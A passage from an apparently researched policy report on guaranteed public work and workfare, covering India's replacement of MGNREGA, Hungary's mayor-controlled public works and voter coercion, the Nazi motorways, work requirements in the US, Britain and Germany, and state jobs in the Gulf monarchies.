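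Some people also fear that the central government will use the fixed allocations to punish states run by its opponents. It had already stopped funding the old program in West Bengal, citing corruption. The freeze began with wage payments in December 2021 and left about 25 million workers without the program. When Down To Earth visited two districts there in 2023, it found more migration, more household debt and more children leaving school.

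The seasonal pause is meant to give farmers enough labor for sowing and harvesting. The government points out that households can still claim all 125 days during the rest of the year. But trade unions say the pause weakens workers' bargaining power, and the research on wages gives them a good argument. If private wages rose because laborers could turn to public work, the pause removes that alternative when farmers need laborers most. The pause could also weaken the insurance against poor rains that Fetzer found, since poor rains had reduced wages especially at harvest.

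Workers' groups demanded that the government stop the change, but it went ahead on schedule. *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* (Nitnaware) describes a coalition that complained of unpaid wages and of facial-recognition attendance checks that excluded workers. *Activists demand repeal of VB-G RAM G* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports a call for nationwide protests on the day the law took effect.

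### The first months of the new program

The new program provided far less work in its first month than the old one had a year earlier. Outlook India's *India's Rural Jobs Plunge Under New Scheme* (2026) gives official figures of 76.7 million person-days in July 2026, down from 153.3 million in July 2025. The number of participating households fell from 14.2 million to 6.9 million. Business Standard's *Rural jobs fall in VB-G RAM-G's first month, Centre cites sowing pause* (2026), using data from two days later, puts the fall in person-days at 55 percent.

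The government attributed the drop to the sowing pause, the monsoon and the difficulty of changing systems, and said that more than 99 percent of those who asked for work had received it. That claim is hard to reconcile with press figures. Business Standard reports that about 10 million households sought work in July, while Outlook India reports that 6.9 million worked. Some of the rest may have turned down an offer or still been waiting for one. The old law had no sowing pause, so any fall in employment that the pause caused was an effect of the new law.

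One month is too short to judge the program, and the decline had begun earlier. Households in the old program averaged 50 days of work in 2024–25 and 43 in 2025–26. The newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that people in the southern state of Kerala worked 15.5 million fewer days between April and August 2026 than in the same months of 2025, but the old law was still in force for three of those five months.

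Work did pick up after July. By September 24 the program had provided 317 million person-days, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026); a crore is ten million. A month later, the government repeated that total and said that about 22.3 million households had received work, according to IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). That is an average of about 14 days per household.

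### How durable is a legal right to work?

MGNREGA lasted 20 years, much longer than the WPA or Argentina's Jefes. More than a decade of that was under Prime Minister Modi, who in 2015 called it a "living monument to the opposition's failures" but whose government kept funding it. Drèze says public pressure defeated early attempts to restrict the program. The legal right probably helped, because a government could end the guarantee only by changing the law in public, not by letting a program expire.

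The right was less effective against gradual weakening. Officials could leave the law in place while wages arrived late and workers' names disappeared from the registry. Courts offered some protection, but they acted slowly. According to The Wire, the Calcutta High Court and the Supreme Court told the central government to pay what it owed West Bengal and restart the program there. By then the state's workers had gone without the program for more than three years. Within weeks Parliament repealed the law, as a majority can do with any right created by ordinary legislation.

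The government still called the replacement a guarantee and promised more days, which suggests it thought openly abolishing the right to work would be unpopular. It changed who has to pay when many people claim that right at once. That obligation can go untested for years in normal times, but people who rely on the guarantee as insurance need it most when a drought, a pandemic or a collapse in employment makes many people apply at once.

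## Hungary's public works and the votes of the rural poor

The public works scheme that Viktor Orbán's government introduced in 2011 became by far the largest of its kind in the European Union. It gave local politicians control over the income of people who had few other ways to earn one, because mayors choose which unemployed villagers get work. Under India's old law, by contrast, villagers could demand work from the state.

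### Between the benefit and the minimum wage

The demand for compulsory work came partly from mayors. In 2008 the mayor of Monok, in Hungary's poor northeast, announced that only welfare claimants who signed up for community work would get benefits, and other councils in the region soon followed. The Socialist government expanded public works the next year, partly to test whether claimants were willing to work. *Public works in Hungary* (Molnár, Bazsalya and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average number of workers rose from 31,000 in 2008 to 87,000 in 2010.

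Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election and made the terms harsher. *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary* (Szombati, 2021) describes how the party cut unemployment assistance from nine months to three, the shortest period in the EU. Claimants lost their benefits if they had done fewer than 30 days of public or other registered work in the previous year. Councils could also exclude people who didn't keep their houses and gardens tidy.

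The government set the pay for public work at 70 percent of the minimum wage to make it better than living on benefits but worse than an ordinary job. In 2014 a public worker received about 49,000 forints a month (€150), while an unemployed person on benefits got 22,800 (€70). Officially, mayors recommended workers and the local labor office decided, but in practice the offices approved whoever the mayors chose.

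The scheme peaked at 223,000 workers in 2016, then shrank as employers ran short of labor and the government pushed people toward ordinary jobs. By 2025 it averaged 65,330 workers, according to State Audit Office figures reported in the newspaper Népszava (Szalai 2026, *Lemerült az Orbán-kormány csodafegyvere*). The state spent 584 billion forints on it between 2020 and 2024, or about €1.7 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates.

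Few of the workers went on to ordinary jobs. The share was 12.9 percent in 2020 and only 6.6 percent by 2025. Of the people who left public work, 58.8 percent returned, typically within three months. The fall in the share finding ordinary jobs doesn't prove that the scheme had become worse at preparing people for work, because those who could most easily find jobs had probably already left. The auditors also point to a lack of local employers, part-time jobs and public transport.

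Villages came to depend on the scheme as much as the workers did. In those with fewer than 1,000 people, public workers made up almost half of council employees. They cleaned streets, maintained public places and helped with social care. But councils had neither the staff nor the money to supervise them properly, and the auditors found no information on how much the work added to local services. It is therefore hard to say how much of it was make-work.

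### One village under two mayors

The government launched the scheme in August 2011 in Gyöngyöspata, a winemaking village about 100 kilometers east of Budapest. Szombati did fieldwork there that year and again in 2014. About 15 percent of the villagers were Roma, Hungary's largest ethnic minority. Most of the Roma had lost their livelihoods when mines and factories closed. Of roughly 100 working-age Romani men, three had jobs and another five worked fairly regularly for local winemakers. None of the Romani women had a job.

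That March, far-right paramilitaries had patrolled the village for 16 days, claiming to protect it from "Gypsy criminals". The mayor resigned, and Oszkár Juhász of Jobbik, then a far-right party, won the election to replace him. Szombati thinks the government chose Gyöngyöspata partly to calm the ethnic conflict.

Juhász used public work as a punishment. Of the first 40 workers, 35 were Roma. Supervisors filmed them at work, and the council used the recordings to expel three for disorderly conduct. Those three lost their benefits for three years. In the next town, Romani women complained to the national ombudsman that officials had excluded them from public work for wearing traditional dress. Police in Gyöngyöspata were also fining Roma for offenses such as dropping cigarette ends, and 70 Roma from the village applied for asylum in Canada.

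A few non-Roma, including three teachers, told Szombati that the mayor's measures were unfair. But the great majority of those he spoke to, around 50 people, were satisfied. They said that there was less petty theft and that the Roma had "fallen in line".

By 2014 public workers had built a community garden and an animal farm, which supplied the kitchen of the local school and kindergarten. That October a Fidesz candidate defeated Juhász, and the harassment of public workers stopped. The Roma in the scheme were generally content with it. One woman said that without her €150 a month she couldn't cook a hot meal every day for her husband and six children. Most poor Romani families thought becoming a working citizen was worth the effort.

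These comments suggest that the workers valued both the job's pay and its standing. But they were comparing public work with a benefit worth less than half as much, in a country whose government treated people without work as undeserving. The job restored some of the respect they had lost partly because of that policy. They might have been just as pleased with a higher benefit and less hostile neighbors.

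The non-Roma villagers agreed that the garden and the farm were useful, but they supported the scheme mainly because it put "idle" Roma to work, so it could have kept much of its legitimacy even if the produce had gone to waste. Their approval also made it harder to improve the jobs, since villagers who wanted the Roma disciplined might have objected to better pay or a free choice of tasks.

Mayors elsewhere treated workers better than Juhász had. Studies that Szombati reviews found mayors who let public workers take seasonal farm jobs or care for sick relatives, and who helped the most productive ones get jobs in a kindergarten. In *Building the 'Work-Based Society'*, Szombati, Kovai and Pulay describe mayors as brokers who fitted the work to the needs of the poor. Mayors relied on public workers to run the village and couldn't pay them bonuses, so they rewarded good workers with favors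 and flexible hours. Most of this research comes from small villages, and Szombati acknowledges that Roma in larger towns may still have faced harsher treatment.

Molnár and colleagues interviewed officials and mayors in 2016 and 2017 and analyzed records of public workers from 2011 to 2014. They too conclude that the scheme eased social tensions in poor rural areas, but they found that the most disadvantaged places had fewer public workers than their long-term unemployment would predict. People whom the mayor left out could end up with nothing. According to Social Europe's *Hungary After Orbán* (2026), about half a million long-term unemployed Hungarians receive no social benefits. Some critics think even the people who got places did badly, and Szalai calls public workers the cheap serfs of impoverished councils.

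### How to ask people about threats

A mayor who controls a family's main income has an obvious way to influence how it votes. Asking public workers whether the mayor has threatened them is unlikely to reveal much, because the most frightened workers have the most reason to say no.

The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young used list experiments to get around this problem. They worked in 93 villages in three counties, according to ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*. In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show everyone a list of things that might have happened during an election campaign. Each person says how many of them happened, without saying which. Both groups see the same harmless items, such as receiving a leaflet, but one group's list also includes the threat. Here is an invented example:

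| | Group without the threat on its list | Group with the threat on its list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Items on the list | 4 | 5 |
| Average number of items that people say happened | 1.80 | 1.90 |

Because chance decided who went into which group, the four harmless items should add about 1.80 to the average in both. The threat accounts for the rest:

Share of people who experienced the threat = 1.90 − 1.80 = 0.10, or 10 percent

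The interviewer can't tell who those people are, except when someone says that all five things happened. But the estimate is imprecise. If people's answers typically differ by about one item, the margin of error in this example is about nine percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. The method also assumes that people count the harmless items the same way whether or not the threat is on the list. People alarmed to see it there might give a lower number to be safe, which would make the estimate too low.

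Mares and Young found evidence that mayors threatened to keep people out of public work if they voted the wrong way. They also found that moneylenders threatened to cut off credit, that council employees offered administrative favors, and that some voters received money or food.

Most voters believed that nobody could find out how they had voted, but a mayor could still see who turned up. Threats were aimed at people with strong and predictable party preferences, and Szombati notes that a party's own core supporters were particularly vulnerable if they depended on benefits. The threats may therefore have been worth making as a way to get reliable supporters to the polls, since frightening opponents into voting would have helped the other side.

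Threats may also win votes from people who are not threatened. In later work, Mares and Young argue that coercion shows that a party is willing to be tough on welfare claimants, which appeals to voters who resent them. This fits the satisfaction that Szombati found among Juhász's non-Roma supporters.

Mares told ScienceBlog that these practices explain how Fidesz kept winning: "The party controls the mayors and they control the distribution of benefits." Her evidence is stronger for the threats than for their effect on election results, because a list experiment can estimate how many people a mayor threatened but not how many of them would otherwise have stayed at home or voted for someone else.

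### Gratitude or fear

Four Hungarian organizations found that the governing parties were more likely to win decisively in places with more public workers, according to Political Capital's *Votes of the poor*. The organizations warned that this was only a correlation and not evidence of fraud. Poor villages may have preferred Fidesz anyway, or the government may have sent more jobs to places that already supported it.

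The economist Balázs Reizer and his co-authors tried to separate these explanations. They used a regression discontinuity, as researchers did in India, but compared settlements close to each other on the map instead of districts close to each other in a ranking. In principle, this can help distinguish gratitude from fear. People in neighboring villages can see much the same results from public works and hear the same news about them. A popular scheme should therefore win votes in both villages, while a mayor can threaten only those who depend on that mayor for a job.

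Corvinus University's *Patronized agents*, a short summary of the research, reports that the government distributed public work in line with Fidesz's political interests. The scheme won votes for Fidesz in national elections and for mayors in local ones. The researchers attribute these votes to people's fear of losing public work, not to the scheme's popularity. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

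Szombati gives more weight to the scheme's benefits. He reports that welfare claimants preferred it to the earlier system because it provided a stable income, and that the rural poor were the party's strongest supporters. Both accounts can be true of the same person. The woman who could feed her six children because of public work had reason both to like the party that created it and to fear the mayor who could take it away. Her vote would express political consent only if she cast it because she liked the party.

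The mayors were dependent too, because the government had reduced councils' financial independence and many villages relied on public works money for basic services. In 2011 József Balázs, the head of the regional development authority, told Juhász that funding in the district would go only to "those I personally vouch for". The conversation leaked and helped turn undecided villagers against Juhász in 2014. Even a mayor who disliked pressuring poor people might do it to protect the village's budget.

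### Motorways and support for Hitler

Public works can also win over people who get no job from them. In *Highway to Hitler*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) studied the building of the Autobahn, Germany's motorway network. They compared how places voted in the election of November 1933 and in the referendum of August 1934 on whether to approve Hitler's taking over the president's powers. Large-scale building began between the two votes, and the number of men working on the motorways rose from 3,000 to 59,000.

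Support for the regime grew more near the construction sites. The researchers estimate that between 8 and 17 percent of nearby voters who had opposed the Nazis changed their minds because of the motorways. If 20 percent of a town had been against the regime, for example, opposition would have fallen to between 16.6 and 18.4 percent.

The Nazis might have built the motorways through places that were already becoming friendlier to them. To check this, Voigtländer and Voth calculated the cheapest routes between the cities that the motorways were meant to connect, given obstacles such as steep ground and rivers. They used these routes as an instrumental variable, because a village on the cheapest route was likely to get a motorway whatever its politics, and they left out the cities at either end. The results were similar.

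Jobs don't seem to explain the change. Unemployment fell about as fast in cities far from the building sites as in cities near them. Stretches of motorway that the government had approved but not yet started had about as much effect as those under construction, and no stretch was open to traffic by August 1934. The roads made almost no difference where people couldn't receive radio broadcasts. Nazi propaganda presented the motorways as proof that the regime was ending the Depression, although the economy had begun to recover before the building started. The effect was also larger in German states that had had unstable governments before 1933, where voters may have been more impressed by a government that got things done.

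These votes were neither free nor fair. Voigtländer and Voth argue that "yes" votes could come from fear, but that "no" votes were a clear sign of opposition. In 1934, the "no" share ranged from 4.6 percent in Nuremberg to 24 percent in Aachen. They found no sign that fraud was more common near the motorways. They can't completely rule out that a regime able to build on this scale also seemed more dangerous to oppose, but they think persuasion is more likely because the regime later became so popular.

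Hitler's government therefore seems to have gained willing support from a project that had given very few voters anything. That support depended on a misleading story about what had revived the economy. Fidesz's additional votes, by contrast, seem to have come from the people who needed the work. An impressive project can influence anyone who hears about it, including voters who neither have nor hope to get a public works job and so can't be swayed by the fear of losing one. A government that wanted votes from mass public works would have reasons to use both impressive projects and that fear.

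### After the defeat of Fidesz

Fidesz lost the election of April 12, 2026, after 16 years in power, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party formed a new government. The defeat doesn't show that the threats had stopped influencing public workers' votes. By 2025 these workers made up less than 1 percent of an electorate of about eight million, down from almost 3 percent in 2016. Even if all of them and some of their relatives had voted for Fidesz out of fear, it would have made little difference to the national result.

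A better test would be whether Fidesz's vote fell less in villages with many public workers than in similar villages with few, but researchers don't appear to have published that comparison yet. The comparison wouldn't by itself show whether gratitude or fear was the motive, since either could have kept public workers loyal until April. Whether they keep supporting Fidesz now that it has lost control of the money should be better evidence, because support based on fear should fade faster than support based on gratitude.

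Fidesz did badly in the first local elections since then, in late August, when candidates backed by Tisza won in three towns and the village of Hajdúbagos. Népszava's *A Tisza által támogatott jelöltek nyertek a vasárnapi időközi választásokon* (2026) quotes Magyar's claim that the countryside had stood by its April decision. Four local contests are very weak evidence of how public workers voted. Tisza also controls the funding now, so a village that depends on public works has the same practical reason to please the new government as it had to please the old one.

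Tisza has kept the scheme. Labor policy did not seem to be an early priority. Járdi (2026) reports in *Mindenkit megdöbbentett a Tisza-kormány* that a month after the government took office, it was still unclear whether labor affairs would have a state secretary. According to Portfolio's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026), the budget Magyar presented in October doubles the family allowance and cuts income tax on the minimum wage to 9 percent. Both changes could weaken mayors' power over poor families, although neither directly concerns public works. The allowance gives parents some income that mayors cannot take away, and the tax cut makes ordinary jobs more attractive to people who can get them.

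The government is also tightening inspections of the councils and other bodies that employ public workers. In 2025 inspectors listed 33,088 workers across 3,569 inspections, but nobody could tell how many different people that was. Portfolio's *Bekeményít a kormány a közmunkásoknál* (2026) reports that from 2027 inspectors can count each worker only once toward their annual targets. They will also check who uses the machines that the scheme pays for, whether goods are in the warehouse, and whether employers put the income from sales back into the program. Such checks could reduce theft and waste, but mayors would still choose the workers and could still threaten to leave someone off the list.

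## Work as a condition of benefits in the United States, Britain and Germany

Governments in the United States, Britain and Germany have also made people work for their benefits, though without giving mayors the power that mayors had in Hungary. Supporters of these rules make two main arguments.

One argument for work requirements is that taxpayers will accept aid more readily if recipients give something back. When Wisconsin's governor, Tommy Thompson, proposed a new welfare program in 1994, he said, "For those who can work, only work should pay." According to Dodenhoff's *Wisconsin Works*, the program treated work as the only activity that was fair to families not on welfare, who had to work for their money.

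The other argument is that work helps recipients by giving them the habits and experience to support themselves. *Reforming Welfare*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that nearly a quarter of American families without a working parent were poor, compared with 4 percent of those headed by a full-time worker. But those workers were earning full-time wages, and unpaid work in return for a benefit can lift a family out of poverty only if it leads to a paid job.

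Critics reply that compulsion takes away people's choice and suggests that officials don't trust them to want a job. They also object that people who meet a work rule can lose their aid because they didn't file the right form to prove it. MDRC, a nonprofit research organization that takes no position on legislation, thinks even the best-run program will penalize some people who can't comply.

### Unpaid work in American welfare trials

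In 1981 Congress let states require unpaid work from people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit that went mostly to single mothers. To test the programs that followed, MDRC randomly assigned people to a mandatory program or to a control group excused from it. Gueron's *State welfare employment initiatives* summarizes the results from six areas.

In most of the programs, people were supposed to look for a job for two to four weeks and, if they found none, work unpaid for about three months. Many people left welfare or found a job first, and enforcement was often loose. Between 3 and 24 percent of those assigned to the programs ever did unpaid work.

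Most participants who answered MDRC's surveys thought the short work requirement was fair. They and their supervisors said the work was useful, not make-work. But most participants thought their employers benefited more from the arrangement than they did, and would have preferred a paid job. They seem to have accepted that they owed something for their benefits, but doubted that they should do an ordinary job without a wage. The surveys left out people who had avoided the work, and opinions might have been harsher if the requirement had lasted for years.

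The evidence that unpaid work led to jobs is weak. In San Diego, 61 percent of people in the program worked at some point over 15 months, compared with 55 percent of the control group, and their average earnings were 23 percent higher. But that program began with help in finding a job. West Virginia's program came closest to testing unpaid work alone, because it made people work for as long as they received benefits. Its evaluation found no increase in employment or earnings. Unemployment in the state was extremely high, and the program's planners had not expected it to lead to many ordinary jobs.

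In *Unpaid Work Experience for Welfare Recipients*, Brock, Butler and Long (1993) reviewed MDRC's trials and concluded that where welfare payments fell, the cause appeared to be the job search and not the unpaid work. The work's value to the public usually outweighed the cost of $700 to $2,100 per participant, but the participants gained few skills.

MDRC later tested 11 programs that combined requirements with services such as training. About three quarters of the control group found jobs within five years without any program. The programs generally raised employment or earnings temporarily, but participants lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages. No program improved participants' earnings over 10 to 15 years. CBPP, a left-leaning think tank, emphasizes that the gains were modest and faded.

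These trials can't show whether the compulsion helped. To test that, researchers would have to offer the same services to two similar groups and make them mandatory for only one. MDRC says it has very little direct evidence of this kind, although both sides in Congress have cited its research.

### New York after the 1996 reform

In 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a law that replaced AFDC with a time-limited program called Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). States had to have a quarter of recipients working at least 20 hours a week by the end of 1997, and half working at least 30 hours by 2002. They could meet these targets by assigning recipients to unpaid work or by ending their benefits.

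New York City assigned more welfare recipients to work than anywhere else. Almost 21,000 had worksite assignments there in November 1999, according to *TANF Work Programs*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. Community Voices Heard, an advocacy group of welfare recipients, surveyed about 500 people. Four in five of the workfare participants said they were doing the same tasks as city employees, according to City Limits, a local magazine. In a smaller follow-up, only 6 percent of participants had found a job. The advocacy group's sample may not have been typical, but the low job-finding rate matches MDRC's finding that unpaid work seldom led to paid work.

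If the survey is right, New York largely avoided make-work but created another grievance. Participants who do the same job as a city employee can reasonably ask why they don't get the same wage, and the employee has reason to fear that the city will stop hiring. The craft unions had a similar objection to the WPA's low pay. Work requirements are easiest to defend as fair when the tasks are useful, but useful tasks are often ones that somebody already does for a living.

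Supporters judged the reform by how many people left welfare. A hearing notice from the U.S. House of Representatives credited TANF's focus on work with helping more than two million people get jobs or stay off the rolls. But the work rules were not the only cause, because the economy was booming in the late 1990s and Congress had expanded tax credits for low-paid workers.

### Medicaid: a requirement without jobs

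In June 2018 Arkansas became the first state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month and report it online, unless they qualified for an exemption. Those who fell short in any three months lost their coverage for the rest of the year. The state didn't create jobs for people who couldn't find work.

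More than 18,000 people in Arkansas lost Medicaid coverage before a federal judge stopped the state's work requirement in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states and published the results that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The share of Arkansans in the affected age group without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent between 2016 and 2018. The requirement did not increase employment. A third of the people subject to it had not heard of it.

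The rule had little chance of increasing employment, because Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the people it covered already met the requirement or should have been exempt. If a rule covers 1,000 people, 950 of whom comply or are exempt, and one in ten of those 950 fails to file the right report, 95 people wrongly lose coverage. Even if officials also remove all 50 who break the rule, about two thirds of the people removed will have been entitled to coverage.

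Congress nevertheless enacted a national Medicaid work requirement in July 2025, to start in most states by January 1, 2027. It covers about 20 million adults aged 19 to 64 who have Medicaid through the expansions that most states chose to make. They must work, volunteer or take part in a work program for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month (Salcedo, 2026, *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1*). Exemptions include parents of children aged 13 or under and people who are pregnant, disabled or medically frail.

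Supporters of Medicaid work requirements want to keep benefits from people they think don't deserve them and to save $300 billion over a decade, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Much of the saving would come from covering fewer people. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the federal government expects Medicaid enrollment to fall by 2.3 million in 2027, and that the Urban Institute, a research organization, projects that 4.9 to 10.1 million people could lose coverage in 2028. The Congressional Budget Office expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

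Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement eight months early, in May 2026, and seems to be repeating Arkansas's experience. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz 2026) reports that people there were losing coverage because of paperwork. Confusion can do harm even before the rule applies. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with kidney cancer, canceled a scan after a hospital told him he was uninsured and a call-center worker blamed the work requirement. State officials say his coverage never lapsed.

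In early December 2026 it was still unclear when most people would face the Medicaid work requirement. On October 29 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down an extra test that would have made it harder for medically frail people to get their exemption. On November 13 the Trump administration offered states a grace period (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). States that accept it don't have to deny or end anyone's coverage under the rule before July 2027, but they must still check who complies. They had until December 11 to decide, and about a dozen had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa planned to start on December 1. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

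### Britain's unpaid placements

Britain's Mandatory Work Activity, which began in 2011, directly tested the argument about work habits. Job center advisers could send people they thought lacked the discipline for employment to unpaid placements of up to 30 hours a week for four weeks. Anyone who refused without good reason could lose their benefit for 13 weeks.

An evaluation published by the Department for Work and Pensions in June 2012 compared people whom advisers had referred to the scheme with similar people who were not referred. Referral led to a small, temporary fall in benefit claims but had no effect on employment. Some of those referred moved onto a benefit for people too ill to work. The fall in claims suggests that the prospect of a placement briefly drove some people off benefits. The government expanded the scheme anyway, then decided in 2015 not to renew it.

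The best-known dispute involved a different program. Cait Reilly, an unemployed geology graduate, was volunteering at a museum, which related to the career she wanted, when officials told her she could lose her benefit unless she took an unpaid placement at Poundland, a discount store. She had to give up the volunteering to take it. Campaigners organized against the companies and charities that took unpaid workers, and several retailers withdrew from the schemes. In 2012 ministers stopped cutting the benefits of young people who left one of the work experience programs early.

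In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulations behind Reilly's placement were invalid because they didn't describe the schemes in the detail that Parliament had required, but it rejected her claim that the placement was forced labor. Parliament had already changed the law retroactively so that the government wouldn't have to repay people whose benefits it had stopped.

The government also spent years resisting requests to name the organizations that hosted placements, arguing that many would pull out if named. Those organizations evidently feared for their reputations, which is a sign that the scheme had weak legitimacy. But campaigners can embarrass a shop even if they don't represent most taxpayers, and many taxpayers may have thought the requirement reasonable.

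### Germany's one-euro jobs

Germany's main workfare program, the one-euro jobs, has produced better evidence about how participants feel. Employment agencies could assign long-term unemployed people to work in the public interest and could cut the benefits of those who refused without good reason. Participants kept their benefits and received an extra €1.40 an hour on average. A typical job lasted a little over four months.

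*The Subjective Well-Being of Workfare Participants* (Knabe, Schöb and Weimann, 2015) draws on 2008 interviews with 366 full-time employees, 348 long-term unemployed people and 341 people in one-euro jobs in or around Berlin and Magdeburg. The interviews used the day reconstruction method, in which people list everything they did the previous day and rate their feelings during each activity. They rated four positive feelings, such as happiness, and four negative ones, such as stress, from 0 to 10. An activity's mood score is the average positive rating minus the average negative one, and the day's score is the average of the activity scores, weighted by how long each activity lasted. For example, someone who scored 2 during eight hours of work and 6 during eight hours of leisure would score 4 for the day.

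| | Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | Mood over the day | Mood while working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time employees | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| People in one-euro jobs | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Long-term unemployed people | 4.6 | 4.2 | – |

People in one-euro jobs were less satisfied with their lives than ordinary employees but had more pleasant days. They enjoyed working much more than the employees did, perhaps partly because they worked shorter days. They also enjoyed most of their free time more than unemployed people did. The gap in mood between people in one-euro jobs and the unemployed came mainly from how they felt during each activity, and only slightly from how they spent the day. If the unemployed had kept their own routines but felt as good during each activity as people in one-euro jobs, the gap would have shrunk by about four fifths.

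After adjusting for income, health, education and other differences, Knabe and colleagues found that life satisfaction was 0.8 points higher among people in one-euro jobs than among unemployed people, and 1.4 points higher among people in ordinary jobs. Workfare was associated with a little over half the gain of an ordinary job. The researchers think the remaining gap reflects status, since people in workfare still didn't have the kind of job that society expected of them.

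But the interviewers found the unemployed at employment offices and the participants at work. A visit to an employment office may put people in a bad mood, and participants who hated their placements may already have left. Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone became happier after starting a one-euro job.

It is also a weak test of compulsion, because 277 of the 341 participants had tried to get their placements. Knabe and colleagues classed 35 people as forced, meaning that they hadn't applied and took part for fear of losing benefits. That number is doubtful, because they also report that only 22 participants gave this fear as their reason.

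| Adjusted advantage over unemployed people | Life satisfaction | Mood over the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary participants | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Forced participants | 1.2 | 0.4 (could be chance) |

Voluntary participants clearly had better days than the unemployed, but forced participants may not have. Even so, the forced participants were at least as satisfied with their lives as the volunteers. The forced group was so small that both differences from the volunteers could be due to chance.

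Other German research that Knabe and colleagues cite found that workfare improved participants' life satisfaction more when they thought it would help them get a job, and less when they found it degrading. How officials treat participants may matter as much as whether they have a formal right to refuse. Austria's voluntary guarantee also improved wellbeing, but it offered proper wages and far more individual support, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from choice.

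Workfare is less useful as a deterrent if participants like it. Economists who model workfare usually assume that people dislike it and will look harder for ordinary jobs to avoid it. In the German survey, a quarter of unemployed people had looked for work the previous day, compared with 2 percent of those in one-euro jobs. Some participants may have had too little time to look, and others may have been content in their placements. The program could still have deterred the people who most disliked the idea, if they found jobs before their placements began, while satisfying those who stayed.

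### Did the work rules make taxpayers more generous?

The American welfare reform of 1996 tested the argument that work requirements make aid more acceptable to taxpayers. In 1994, 62 percent of Americans thought the government spent too much on welfare, according to The Society Pages' *Welfare reform attitudes and single mothers employment* (2016). Some liberals hoped that requiring work would reduce this hostility, weaken the connection many white Americans made between welfare and race, and eventually persuade the public to support more spending against poverty.

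In *A Public Transformed?*, Soss and Schram (2007) found few changes in public opinion after the reform. Their 2006 working paper reports that welfare became a less prominent political issue. They suggest that welfare was highly visible in politics but distant from most people's lives, so few voters saw firsthand how the program had changed.

Views of welfare recipients became more positive between surveys in 1994 and 2001. People seem to have responded to the law's passage rather than to a belief that it had succeeded. But hostility to welfare had jumped by almost 20 points around the 1992 election, and The Society Pages argues that it tends to rise when a Democrat is president. Because the comparison starts at the peak, the improvement may reflect the end of a temporary surge rather than an effect of the reform.

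Political scientists Joshua Dyck and Laura Hussey examined race, using national election surveys from 1992, 1996, 2000 and 2004. Good Authority's *A deracialization of welfare attitudes* notes that by 2004 many more Americans considered the reform a success. Yet negative views of Black people predicted opposition to welfare spending as strongly that year as they had a decade earlier, according to the abstract quoted by Spence, in *The End of Welfare as We Know It*. Both findings can be true because average opposition to welfare can fall while people with the most negative racial attitudes remain the most opposed.

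None of this research can show what would have happened without the reform. Voters might have demanded deeper cuts, in which case the work rules protected the aid that remained. But for every 100 families with children in poverty, the number receiving cash welfare fell from 68 in 1996 to 21 in 2020. The decline resulted from decisions by legislators and state officials, so it doesn't measure public opinion directly. It does show that a government can impose work requirements to make aid acceptable and then provide much less of it.

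## State jobs for citizens in the Gulf oil monarchies

For decades, citizens of the Gulf oil monarchies could expect a well-paid government job with light duties and little risk of dismissal, almost the reverse of workfare. Their governments could afford this because oil and foreign workers produced most of the national income.

The Gulf monarchies are a closer parallel to mass automation than the United States of the 1930s. American relief workers had lost their earlier jobs because the economy collapsed, and most found other work once it recovered. Kuwait and Qatar grew rich without needing most of their citizens to work, so their rulers had to decide how much of the money to share and how.

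Foreign workers are an imperfect parallel to machines because they can suffer. In an opinion article, *The End of the Gulf Model?*, Frisch (2026) argues that the region's economies depend on keeping migrant workers vulnerable. Migrants bore part of the burden of supporting state jobs for citizens.

### How citizens came to work for the state

Herb (2017), in *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*, explains how citizens came to work mainly for the state and foreigners for private employers. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates earn so much oil and gas revenue per citizen that they can hire most citizens who finish secondary school or college, at wages that support a rich-country standard of living. Private employers want cheaper labor, so they bring in foreigners. The state rarely grants them citizenship, because every new citizen would have a claim on the same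 oil money. In the Emirates, foreigners make up 88 percent of the population.

In some of the six Gulf monarchies, foreigners hold up to 99 percent of private-sector jobs, according to Bose's *Regulating Passport-Based Wage Differentials in the Gulf* (2026). Citizens work mostly for the government. In Kuwait, 335,000 citizens held public jobs in 2018 and 64,000 held private ones, according to Hertog's *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*, so the state employed 84 percent of working Kuwaitis. Saudi Arabia has many more citizens than Kuwait and less oil income per citizen, but civil service wages still take up almost half of its budget, according to DW's *Growing Gulf states culture clash pits migrants vs. locals* (2025).

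Only part of this employment is created work. Any country needs teachers, police officers and tax clerks, and the Gulf states would employ many of these people anyway. The created jobs are the extra ones that governments add to get money to citizens. Free health care and cheap electricity make citizens better off without giving them cash to spend, as *The Wages of Oil* points out, and a state salary provides that cash.

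Private employers find it hard to match state pay. In the Emirates, public salaries average 16,800 dirhams a month (about $4,600), compared with 14,200 in the private sector, according to the financial news site Argaam. Public employees also work shorter hours. The pay gap is wider for young citizens without special skills, who would compete with migrants for private jobs. In Saudi Arabia in 2024, foreigners earned an average of 4,376 riyals a month, while citizens earned 10,159.

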